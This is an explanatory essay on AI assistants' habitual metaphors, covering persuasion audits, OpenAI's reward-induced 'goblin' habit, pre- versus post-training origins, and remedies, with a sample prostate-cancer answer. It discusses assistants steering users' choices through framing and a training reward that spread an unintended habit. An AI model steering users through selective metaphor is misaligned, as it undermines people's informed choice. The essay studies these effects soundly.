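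OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), the equivalent document for the models behind ChatGPT, forbids the assistant from steering users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", and lists selective emphasis as one form of steering. This rule doesn't cover metaphors used out of habit, because they don't serve an agenda. Under a separate rule, the assistant should by default take an objective point of view and, where that is appropriate, avoid subjective terms. Calling a disagreement a fight could break this second rule even without an agenda, but users and developers can change this default.

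OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a version of the spec in October 2026 organised around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A metaphor that steered users would work against that aim, even if no one intended it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model can still take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively.

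In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares the two versions of the spec and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. He quotes a new passage warning that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides what someone "really" wants. That seems to rule out choosing a metaphor to steer users toward what the model thinks is best for them.

Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed style rules, and that style should now depend more on what users prefer. Relying on user preferences makes sense for answer length, which users can see and complain about, but it helps less with a metaphor that influences them without their noticing.

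Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique is meant to materially distort people's behaviour, or does so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

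A metaphor isn't subliminal in the usual sense, because the user can read it. It's less clear whether the other category also excludes unplanned habits. The word "purposefully" suggests that it does, but under Recital 29 of the Act, a provider doesn't have to intend the harm. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices also accept that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it.

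The remaining conditions are harder to meet. Changing three decisions in a hundred is weak evidence that users have lost the ability to make an informed choice, and most disputes with colleagues don't end in significant harm. An ordinary metaphor habit is therefore very probably legal. A habit that led patients to refuse effective treatment would be more serious, but the cancer experiments didn't measure treatment choices, and the battle metaphor had no clear effect on whether people would put off seeing a doctor.

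### How persuasion audits work now

One kind of audit checks whether models follow their developers' rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models this way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's then-current constitution, and GPT-4.1 scored 79% on OpenAI's rules, with lower marks for avoiding political manipulation. Such an audit needs a rule to test against. It could also pass every answer that contains a battle metaphor, because each may be reasonable by itself and the habit appears only across many answers.

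A persuasion audit measures how much, and in what direction, a model changes people's views or choices. Researchers usually tell the model which position to argue. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) did this in an experiment with 5,198 people, the first in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. Participants watched an unrelated video, watched a teacher argue that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents, or discussed the policy with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers told the model to persuade people by building rapport, acknowledging emotions and answering objections. It wrote about 258 words in a typical conversation.

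| Increase in support, on a five-point scale | Immediately | After five weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.363 | 0.206 |
| Teacher's video | 0.349 | 0.196 |

The chatbot was about as persuasive as the video, and 57% of its effect remained after five weeks. Whether the chatbot introduced itself as an AI or a human made no detectable difference. In a second experiment, on three issues, real campaign ads of up to a minute were slightly more persuasive than the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

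Chen and colleagues point out that a message has to reach people before it can persuade them. They estimated that persuading one voter with a chatbot would cost $48 to $74, including the cost of getting voters to talk to it, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. But they concluded that chatbots probably didn't yet pose a substantial threat to democracy, because campaigns would find it hard to get large numbers of voters to talk to one. This reasoning doesn't apply to an assistant's metaphors, because users have already come to the assistant with a question and reaching them costs nothing extra.

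They also criticise audits that ask people how persuasive a message seems, as OpenAI's assessment of its o1 model mainly did in 2024. Perceived persuasiveness rarely correlates with a message's actual effect. An auditor who asks a panel whether "battle" sounds manipulative would make the same mistake.

### What an assigned position hides

An audit that tells a model what to argue can miss a metaphor habit. The instructions change the model's wording, so a chatbot trying to build rapport and answer objections may not use the metaphors that ordinary users see. The audit also measures only support for the assigned position, such as a view on immigration policy, so it won't detect whether a battle metaphor makes users more likely to copy in their manager.

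Even an audit on the right topic can hide the effect. Imagine that one chatbot argues for making a formal complaint and another argues against it, and that their arguments move people by 10 points in the intended direction. Both also use battle metaphors, which add two points in favour of complaining. Compared with people who had no conversation, support for complaining is 12 points higher with the first chatbot and eight points lower with the second. The auditor would probably report that the model can move people by an average of 10 points:

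(12 + 8) / 2 = 10

The metaphor's contribution has vanished. Keeping the signs brings it back:

(12 − 8) / 2 = 2

But these two points could also mean that the arguments for complaining were better. If the model refuses to argue for either side, it will appear to have no influence, even though its everyday answers still contain the metaphor.

To find metaphors that a model uses out of habit rather than to serve a goal, the auditor has to collect its answers to ordinary questions without giving it a goal. The auditor then identifies the metaphors the model uses most often and tests those answers against literal controls, as described earlier.

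### The argument from scale

If a metaphor changes 1% of choices and a million people face the decision, 10,000 of them will choose differently, all in the same direction. A 1% effect is plausible because the average effect of word-level framing in the political experiments was equivalent to about two percentage points, though those experiments measured opinions rather than decisions.

The figure of 10,000 assumes that everyone sees the metaphor, that its effect lasts until they decide and that nobody else's advice undoes it. A more careful estimate would be:

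changed choices = people × share who see the metaphor × effect on those who see it × share of the effect that lasts × share that other advice doesn't undo

Suppose 30% of the million see the metaphor and half of its effect survives conversations with friends and colleagues. If 57% of the effect lasts, as with Chen and colleagues' chatbot, the estimate is:

1,000,000 × 0.30 × 0.01 × 0.57 × 0.50 = 855

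The first and last shares are invented, and nobody knows whether a metaphor's effect fades at the same rate as an argument's. The effect would fade less for someone who decides within the hour, and it might be stronger for someone who sees the metaphor every day. Still, realistic assumptions could easily reduce the headline figure by a factor of ten.

Whether an assistant's metaphors shift decisions more than human advisers' do also depends on how much the advisers' metaphors already agree. Imagine a thousand advisers with a thousand clients each, where each adviser's favourite metaphor changes the decisions of ten clients. If each metaphor is equally likely to push either way, most of these changes cancel, typically leaving a net shift of about 300 people. But advisers share a language and often a profession. If 60% of them use battle metaphors and the other 40% use metaphors with an equal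 and opposite effect, the net shift is 2,000. Replacing them all with an assistant that always uses battle metaphors would raise it to 10,000. If every adviser already used battle metaphors, the net shift would be 10,000 with or without the assistant.

In each of these cases, 10,000 people decide differently because of a metaphor, so an individual user is no worse off for having heard it from a machine. The harm of a one-sided push is mainly to society. Thousands of extra complaints could overwhelm the people who handle them. A poor choice can also start to look normal if few people choose the alternative and can report how it went.

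A serious objection is that a small push mostly moves people who were nearly undecided. If a user was torn between a complaint and a quiet talk, switching may leave her little worse off by her own estimate. But her estimate could be wrong. Someone can be evenly torn between surgery and waiting when one is much more dangerous.

Scale also multiplies good influence. If a metaphor helps 10,000 people avoid a needless complaint, its reach is a benefit. Wide reach is therefore a reason for developers to find out which decisions a metaphor encourages, but it isn't evidence that the metaphor's influence is harmful.

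### What an auditor should establish

An auditor should first check which way a metaphor pushes users and whether the facts support that direction. One way is to write two matched versions of a problem. In one, a colleague has taken credit on purpose, and in the other, he has misunderstood who was supposed to present the work. If the assistant uses a battle metaphor in 60% of its answers to the first and 5% of its answers to the second, users can learn something about their situation from the metaphor. If the figures are 60% and 55%, they can learn almost nothing from it, and it pushes both groups the same way.

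The auditor should report the size of the effect as the difference in choices between users who read the metaphor and users who read the literal control, with a margin of error. To judge the effect on society, the auditor also needs to know how many users see the metaphor and what they would have read otherwise.

The size of effect that matters depends on the stakes. A shift of three percentage points might be tolerable for a choice about how to organise a meeting, which people can reverse the following week. A shift of half a percentage point in decisions about cancer treatment would affect 5,000 patients in a million, some of whom couldn't undo the result. The auditor should set these limits before seeing the data, preferably with advice from experts in the field.

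In the crime experiments, remembering the metaphor didn't seem to protect readers from its influence. An auditor should therefore ask readers whether they think the wording could have affected them, and check whether those who say yes were less affected than the rest. If they weren't, users' ability to notice and question a metaphor is a poor defence of it.

To find out whether users would object, the auditor can show participants both versions afterwards, explain the measured effect and let them change their decision. Asking only "Do you mind that this influenced you?" would probably exaggerate the objections, because many people dislike the idea of any hidden influence. To correct for this, the auditor could give a second group the same explanation about the literal version. If 40% object to the metaphor and 35% object to the plain wording, few of the objections are specifically to the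 metaphor. Some people will insist that the metaphor didn't affect them, so the auditor should also ask whether they would want the assistant to use it with other people.

No formula can combine these answers, but some cases are easy. A verbal tic such as "delve" is only a matter of style. If an assistant describes both healthy and failing projects as patients, and the metaphor shifts decisions by two points but doesn't bother users, the developer has a routine defect to fix. If a battle metaphor makes cancer patients more likely to choose a harsher treatment, and many of them object when they find out, the developer should fix it before releasing the model, even if the effect is small. Patients who think of themselves as fighters might want to keep the metaphor, and the assistant could still use it with those who bring it up first.

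## How training produces a metaphor habit, and how to change it

The best-documented case of an assistant acquiring a metaphor habit is that of OpenAI's models, which habitually mentioned goblins. The company traced the habit to one of the rewards it used in training. The case shows how a habit can develop and spread without anyone intending it. OpenAI counted how often its models mentioned goblins but didn't study what users did next, so the case gives no evidence that the habit changed users' decisions.

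### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the habit to GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, when its models began using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. A model might call a software bug a little goblin. Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, so the company checked it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins in its responses asked for them to be included. "Goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT since the launch, and "gremlin" 52% more common. The timing suggested that something about the new model was responsible. But OpenAI doesn't say how common the words had been before, and it was not very alarmed by the increase.

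The creatures became much more common a few months later, with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the one called "Nerdy" came with instructions to be playful. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. If the models had simply picked up an internet trend, the mentions should have been spread more evenly.

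The playful instructions could explain why Nerdy answers were whimsical, but not why goblins became more common from one model to the next. OpenAI therefore examined its reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model produces many answers, each answer gets a score called a reward, and the model becomes more likely to write the kinds of answer that score well. Staff compared answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that didn't. If the tasks had differed, the goblin answers might have scored well only because goblins turned up in more playful tasks. One reward, designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, gave higher scores to answers with the creatures in 76.2% of the datasets audited. That figure doesn't show how much higher the scores were.

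OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model was being Nerdy, so it still had to explain why goblins appeared in other answers. It tracked mentions of goblins during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from Nerdy answers to ordinary ones. This is the most likely explanation, but something else in training could have raised both rates. Training the same model again without the reward would have settled the question, but OpenAI doesn't describe doing this.

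Finally, OpenAI searched the example answers it had used to train GPT-5.5 and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Developers often reuse a model's answers as training examples, which can create a loop. The reward makes goblins more common, some of the answers that mention them become training examples, and the model trained on those examples mentions them even more. This would explain why GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had, even though GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were justified.

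People outside OpenAI found the habit harder to identify. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, an April 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, asked five GPT models what they would want to discuss in a conversation about fantasy and adventure. Only two of the 50 answers mentioned goblins. The post took this and similar results as evidence against training as the cause, but OpenAI's data later contradicted that conclusion. Short questions evidently missed a habit concentrated in certain settings, and an audit of an assistant's metaphors could miss one in the same way.

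### The goblins after GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before the company found the cause. 爱范儿's *一夜之间，GPT-5.6来了，Codex没了，Claude急了* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch of GPT-5.6 that July, says that an OpenAI researcher declared the problem fixed and said the new model would mention goblins only in moderation, where they were cute or fitting.

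That report is second-hand and gives no figures, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a count for GPT-5.6 or any later model. If the habit did fade, nobody outside the company can tell whether removing the reward or filtering the data contributed more, because OpenAI did both.

Other habits have taken its place. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study by the marketing firm Graphite, compared 10,000 human articles with 90,000 that nine models wrote on the same topics. GPT-6 Astra overused about 3,700 words and phrases, slightly more than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but only 45% of the phrases overused by either model were overused by both. Sol wrote "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, and Astra wrote "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. Most of these phrases have nothing to do with metaphor, but "less like a … and more like" does, and Claude Opus 5 used it about 105 times as often as human writers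 did. A developer that has removed a metaphor from one model therefore can't assume that the next will be free of habits, and has to count its overused phrases again.

### Pre-training and post-training

A model's training has two main phases. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. In post-training, examples and rewards shape how it answers. OpenAI's models came to mention goblins more often during post-training, but the habit may have started earlier. Commenters on the LessWrong post pointed out that "gremlin" is an old aviation joke and that an early manual for the Unix operating system described a gnome collecting the characters a user types. The reward may have strengthened a way of talking about machines that the model had already learned from people.

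Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested whether post-training creates such preferences or only brings them out. They first collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions from versions of four open models saved at successive stages of post-training. After the first stage, in which a model learns from example answers, the answers to most questions already had an average similarity above 0.7. Later stages, which used ranked answers and rewards, raised it only modestly, so rewards don't seem to be the main cause of sameness in these models. But the comparison didn't include the models from before post-training, so it can't show how much the first stage added.

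The next experiments started from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model that had only been through pre-training. Fortier and colleagues trained it on 950 ordinary examples and 30 that showed how to answer a request for a metaphor. None of the 30 covered the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope). The model still developed a favourite source of metaphors for every topic except hope, so the preference must have come from somewhere else, most likely pre-training.

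They then added a single metaphor for each topic to the training examples. When the metaphor used the source that the model already favoured, 48% to 92% of the model's answers then used that source, depending on the topic, compared with only 1% to 12% when it used the sixth most common source. The model didn't adopt comparisons with food at all. After training on an example that called time a sandwich, it still described time as a river in 48% of its answers.

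In a follow-up experiment by Fortier and colleagues, a model learned an implausible metaphor for time from five to seven copies in a training set of fewer than 1,000 examples. This result contradicts their conclusion that training on examples can amplify a preference but not introduce one. A company's training data could easily contain a phrase more often than theirs, as OpenAI's did.

The strongest evidence for pre-training comes from base models with no further training. Asked to complete "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", Llama compared time to all sorts of things, including a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, as an assistant might, it settled on one favourite. These are the most common sources with that opening:

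| Base model | Time | Doubt | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | river, 87% | shadow, 51% | bridge, 21% |
| OLMo 3 7B | thief, 85% | shadow, 30% | bridge, 56% |
| Qwen3 8B | thief, 76% | shadow, 37% | bridge, 43% |

Models from three developers gave similar answers about doubt and language before any of them had been trained as assistants. But pre-training text now includes a lot of writing by older assistants, which Fortier and colleagues suggest may be why Qwen3 needed less prompting than the others to narrow its answers. The phrase "Happy to help" might lead models to reproduce that writing in particular. If so, some of the similarity that seems to come from pre-training originated in the post-training of other models.

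Other research gives post-training a larger role. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) describes a study that traced one open model's recurring stories about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. The paper also cites work in which training on examples preserved variety but training on people's preferences reduced it, possibly because people tend to prefer what is familiar.

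These results don't show what percentage of a metaphor habit comes from each training phase, and the split probably differs between metaphors. Comparing time to a river or a thief is old enough that a model could learn it from almost any library. Goblin metaphors became a habit only because training rewarded them. People constantly use "battle" for illness or conflict, so a model seems more likely to pick it up from ordinary text, as with the river, but a reward for lively or sympathetic prose could still make it more common. Cleaning up the post-training data may therefore do little about a metaphor that the model would prefer even without that data.

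### Banning the metaphor

OpenAI's quickest remedy was an instruction. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, OpenAI twice told GPT-5.5, in its instructions for the coding agent Codex, never to talk about goblins, pigeons or various other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Such a ban takes almost no effort to add and may work on a model that has already finished training, though OpenAI gives no figures for its effect. It does nothing for people who use the model without those instructions, as on the model-comparison site Arena, which *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes and which had no such ban.

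Instructions can have side effects too. *Antislop* warns that telling a model to avoid certain words may backfire, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant does. The LessWrong post includes a test in which GPT-5.5 had to say in one word whether goblins were good or bad. It answered "bad" all ten times with no instructions, and "good" all ten times with the Codex instructions. The change was presumably unintended, but the ban may not have caused it, since those instructions contain much else.

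The best-measured failure is that one habit replaces another. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had 20 models write 44,782 stories under eight methods and counted the characters' names, because models reuse a few names, such as Elara and Elias, far too often. Models given a list of forbidden names began to overuse others. The share of names found in official name registers also fell by more than half, so many of the replacements were probably invented. An assistant told not to call cancer a battle might likewise call it a journey every time, and "journey" may affect readers too.

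A developer can also enforce a ban while the model is writing. *Antislop* presents a program that goes back to the start of any forbidden phrase that appears and makes the model choose a different word. It removed every one of up to 8,000 forbidden patterns from one model's stories without making them worse, as rated by another model, but going back slowed the writing by 69% to 96%. The researchers then used the program's corrections to train the model. The trained model avoided 83% to 92% of the patterns, and its writing quality stayed within 1% of the original.

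Those methods suit phrases better than metaphors. A list can contain a fixed phrase such as "voice barely above a whisper", but battle metaphors also include "beat", "strike", "defences" and "hold your fire", all of which have literal uses. A strict list would interfere with answers about real wars, and a short one would let the model make the same comparison in other words. The program can apply a weaker ban, which still allows a word where the context makes it very likely, such as "tapestry" in an essay about tapestries. A weaker ban might also allow "fight" in an answer about cancer, because the model is so likely to use it there.

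### Changing the rewards and the data

Removing the reward addresses the cause, and the goblin case is the best evidence for this approach. But the right reward can be hard to find. "Goblin" is a rare word that is easy to search for, whereas a reward that favours battle metaphors would show up only if someone had labelled the metaphors first. The reward may also serve a legitimate purpose. OpenAI wanted one of its personalities to be playful, and a developer that wants its assistant to sound warm or vivid won't want to lose that style along with a metaphor. Removing a reward also can't undo what a model has already learned, or what later models will learn from its answers.

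Filtering the data deals with those answers, but it requires judgement. A filter that deleted every mention of a creature would have deleted the legitimate mentions of frogs. Most uses of "fight" may be harmless, and deleting them all could leave the model worse at discussing history or the immune system. Fortier and colleagues' model also preferred certain metaphors that its post-training examples didn't contain, which suggests that a developer could remove all battle metaphors from its own examples and still have an assistant that uses them.

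Another approach is to reward variety. Diverse Preference Optimization trains a model on pairs of answers chosen for rarity as well as quality. Mozo Quesada and colleagues got variety without any training. A model writes a story with blanks for the names and proposes five sets of names, each with a probability. A program then picks a set, favouring names the model has seldom used. The chance that two characters picked at random would share a name fell from 7.3% to 0.4%. By the formula given earlier for the effective number of metaphors, the effective number of names rose from roughly 14 to 250. The names stayed about as realistic as before, but each story needed extra calls to the model.

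Names are unusually easy to vary, because a story about Elara works just as well if she is called Nadia. But a metaphor affects the verbs around it and often the order of the facts, so the assistant would have to choose it before writing. The company would also need to keep a running count of metaphors across conversations. Even if all that worked, variety would only make the assistant less likely to push society in one direction. Each user would still read one metaphor, picked more or less at random, and two patients with the same diagnosis might lean towards different treatments because they had read different metaphors.

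### Changing what the user reads around the metaphor

The remaining remedies leave the metaphor in the answer or let the user decide whether to keep it. An assistant can offer two metaphors, such as a fight and a knot for the dispute at work, and say what each would suggest. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky showed people the virus and the beast side by side, many could match the policies to the metaphors, though the researchers didn't test whether seeing both made people less susceptible to either. Two metaphors make an answer longer, and they need to suggest different responses, which a battle and a siege would not. The first might also influence the user more than the second, since a metaphor seemed to have more influence in one of the crime experiments when it came at the start.

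Adding a literal restatement is simpler. After the metaphor, the assistant says the same thing in plain words so the user can check the comparison against the facts. This can fail if people don't read the restatement, just as some pupils in the Chinese school study didn't return to the textbook once an answer seemed clear. Putting the plain statement first would reduce this risk. It would also make the metaphor easier to leave out, since a reader who already understands the point may not need it.

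An assistant could also avoid metaphors for the user's situation unless the user has used one first. This respects people who have chosen their own way of talking about an illness, and it keeps the assistant's habit out of conversations where nobody asked for it. If the user already thinks of the problem as a fight, repeating the word may also have little further effect. But a user who describes a misunderstanding as a war may most need another description. Models already tend to agree with users' stated opinions, and following their metaphors could make that worse. The assistant can reduce this risk by accepting the user's word while questioning what seems to follow from it.

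### When a metaphor is worth keeping

Removing every metaphor would be a mistake even if it were possible, because some help people understand things they have never seen. The evidence for this is modest. In the school study, GPT-4o's analogies seemed to help pupils with biology, but it was unclear whether they helped with physics. The vaccination experiment suggests that a metaphor can affect understanding without detectably changing opinions.

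The value of a metaphor depends on what it explains. Describing plasma cells as factories that make antibodies may help someone who has never heard of them, and the comparison doesn't favour one treatment over another. The woman whose colleague took credit for her work already knows what a disagreement is, so calling hers a fight explains nothing new, but it suggests what to do. A developer could reasonably allow metaphors that explain how something works and discourage those that mainly describe a choice.

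Some metaphors do both. "The cancer has invaded nearby tissue" explains how the cancer spreads and also suggests an enemy. In those cases the assistant could wait until the user seems confused before using the metaphor, as the Chinese doctors often did. Until then its answers would lose some liveliness, which some users would miss.

### A cancer answer, revised

Suppose a man writes that he has low-risk prostate cancer. His doctor has offered him surgery or active surveillance, which means regular tests with treatment only if the cancer grows, and he asks how to think about the choice. An assistant with a battle habit might reply:

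> You're facing a slow-moving enemy. Low-risk prostate cancer often never causes harm. Surgery would attack it now but can leave lasting problems with bladder control and erections. Active surveillance means holding your fire while your doctors use regular blood tests, scans and biopsies to watch for an advance. If one comes, you can still strike. You have time to plan your campaign, so you could ask your doctor what would make treatment necessary.

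The facts are correct, but "holding your fire" makes surveillance sound like a pause before the real treatment, although many men never need anything more. The phrase also implies an enemy, and people don't usually leave an enemy alone when they could destroy it. We don't know whether the wording would lead more men to choose surgery, but it gives them no medical reason to.

With a literal restatement, the assistant would keep that answer and add:

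> This cancer grows slowly and may never harm you. You can have surgery now and accept the risk of side effects, or have regular tests and be treated only if the cancer grows.

This makes the answer 50% longer. The two options now look more equal, but the man reads about an enemy first and may stop before the end.

If the assistant followed the user's own metaphor instead, it would use none here, because he didn't:

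> Low-risk prostate cancer usually grows slowly and often never causes harm. Surgery would remove the cancer now, but it can leave lasting problems with bladder control and erections. Active surveillance means having regular blood tests, scans and biopsies to check whether the cancer is growing. If it is, you can still have treatment. You have time to decide, so you could ask your doctor what would make treatment necessary.

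This version is shorter than the restated one and loses no information, so it is the better answer to this question. "Surveillance" is a word from policing and war, but the assistant has to keep it because the doctor will use it.

If the man had written "I want to fight this", the assistant might seem to ignore him by giving the plain answer. It could begin, "Surgery and active surveillance are both ways to fight this cancer." This keeps his word without implying that fighting means operating. If the assistant applied the word only to surveillance, it would be using his metaphor to steer him toward surveillance.
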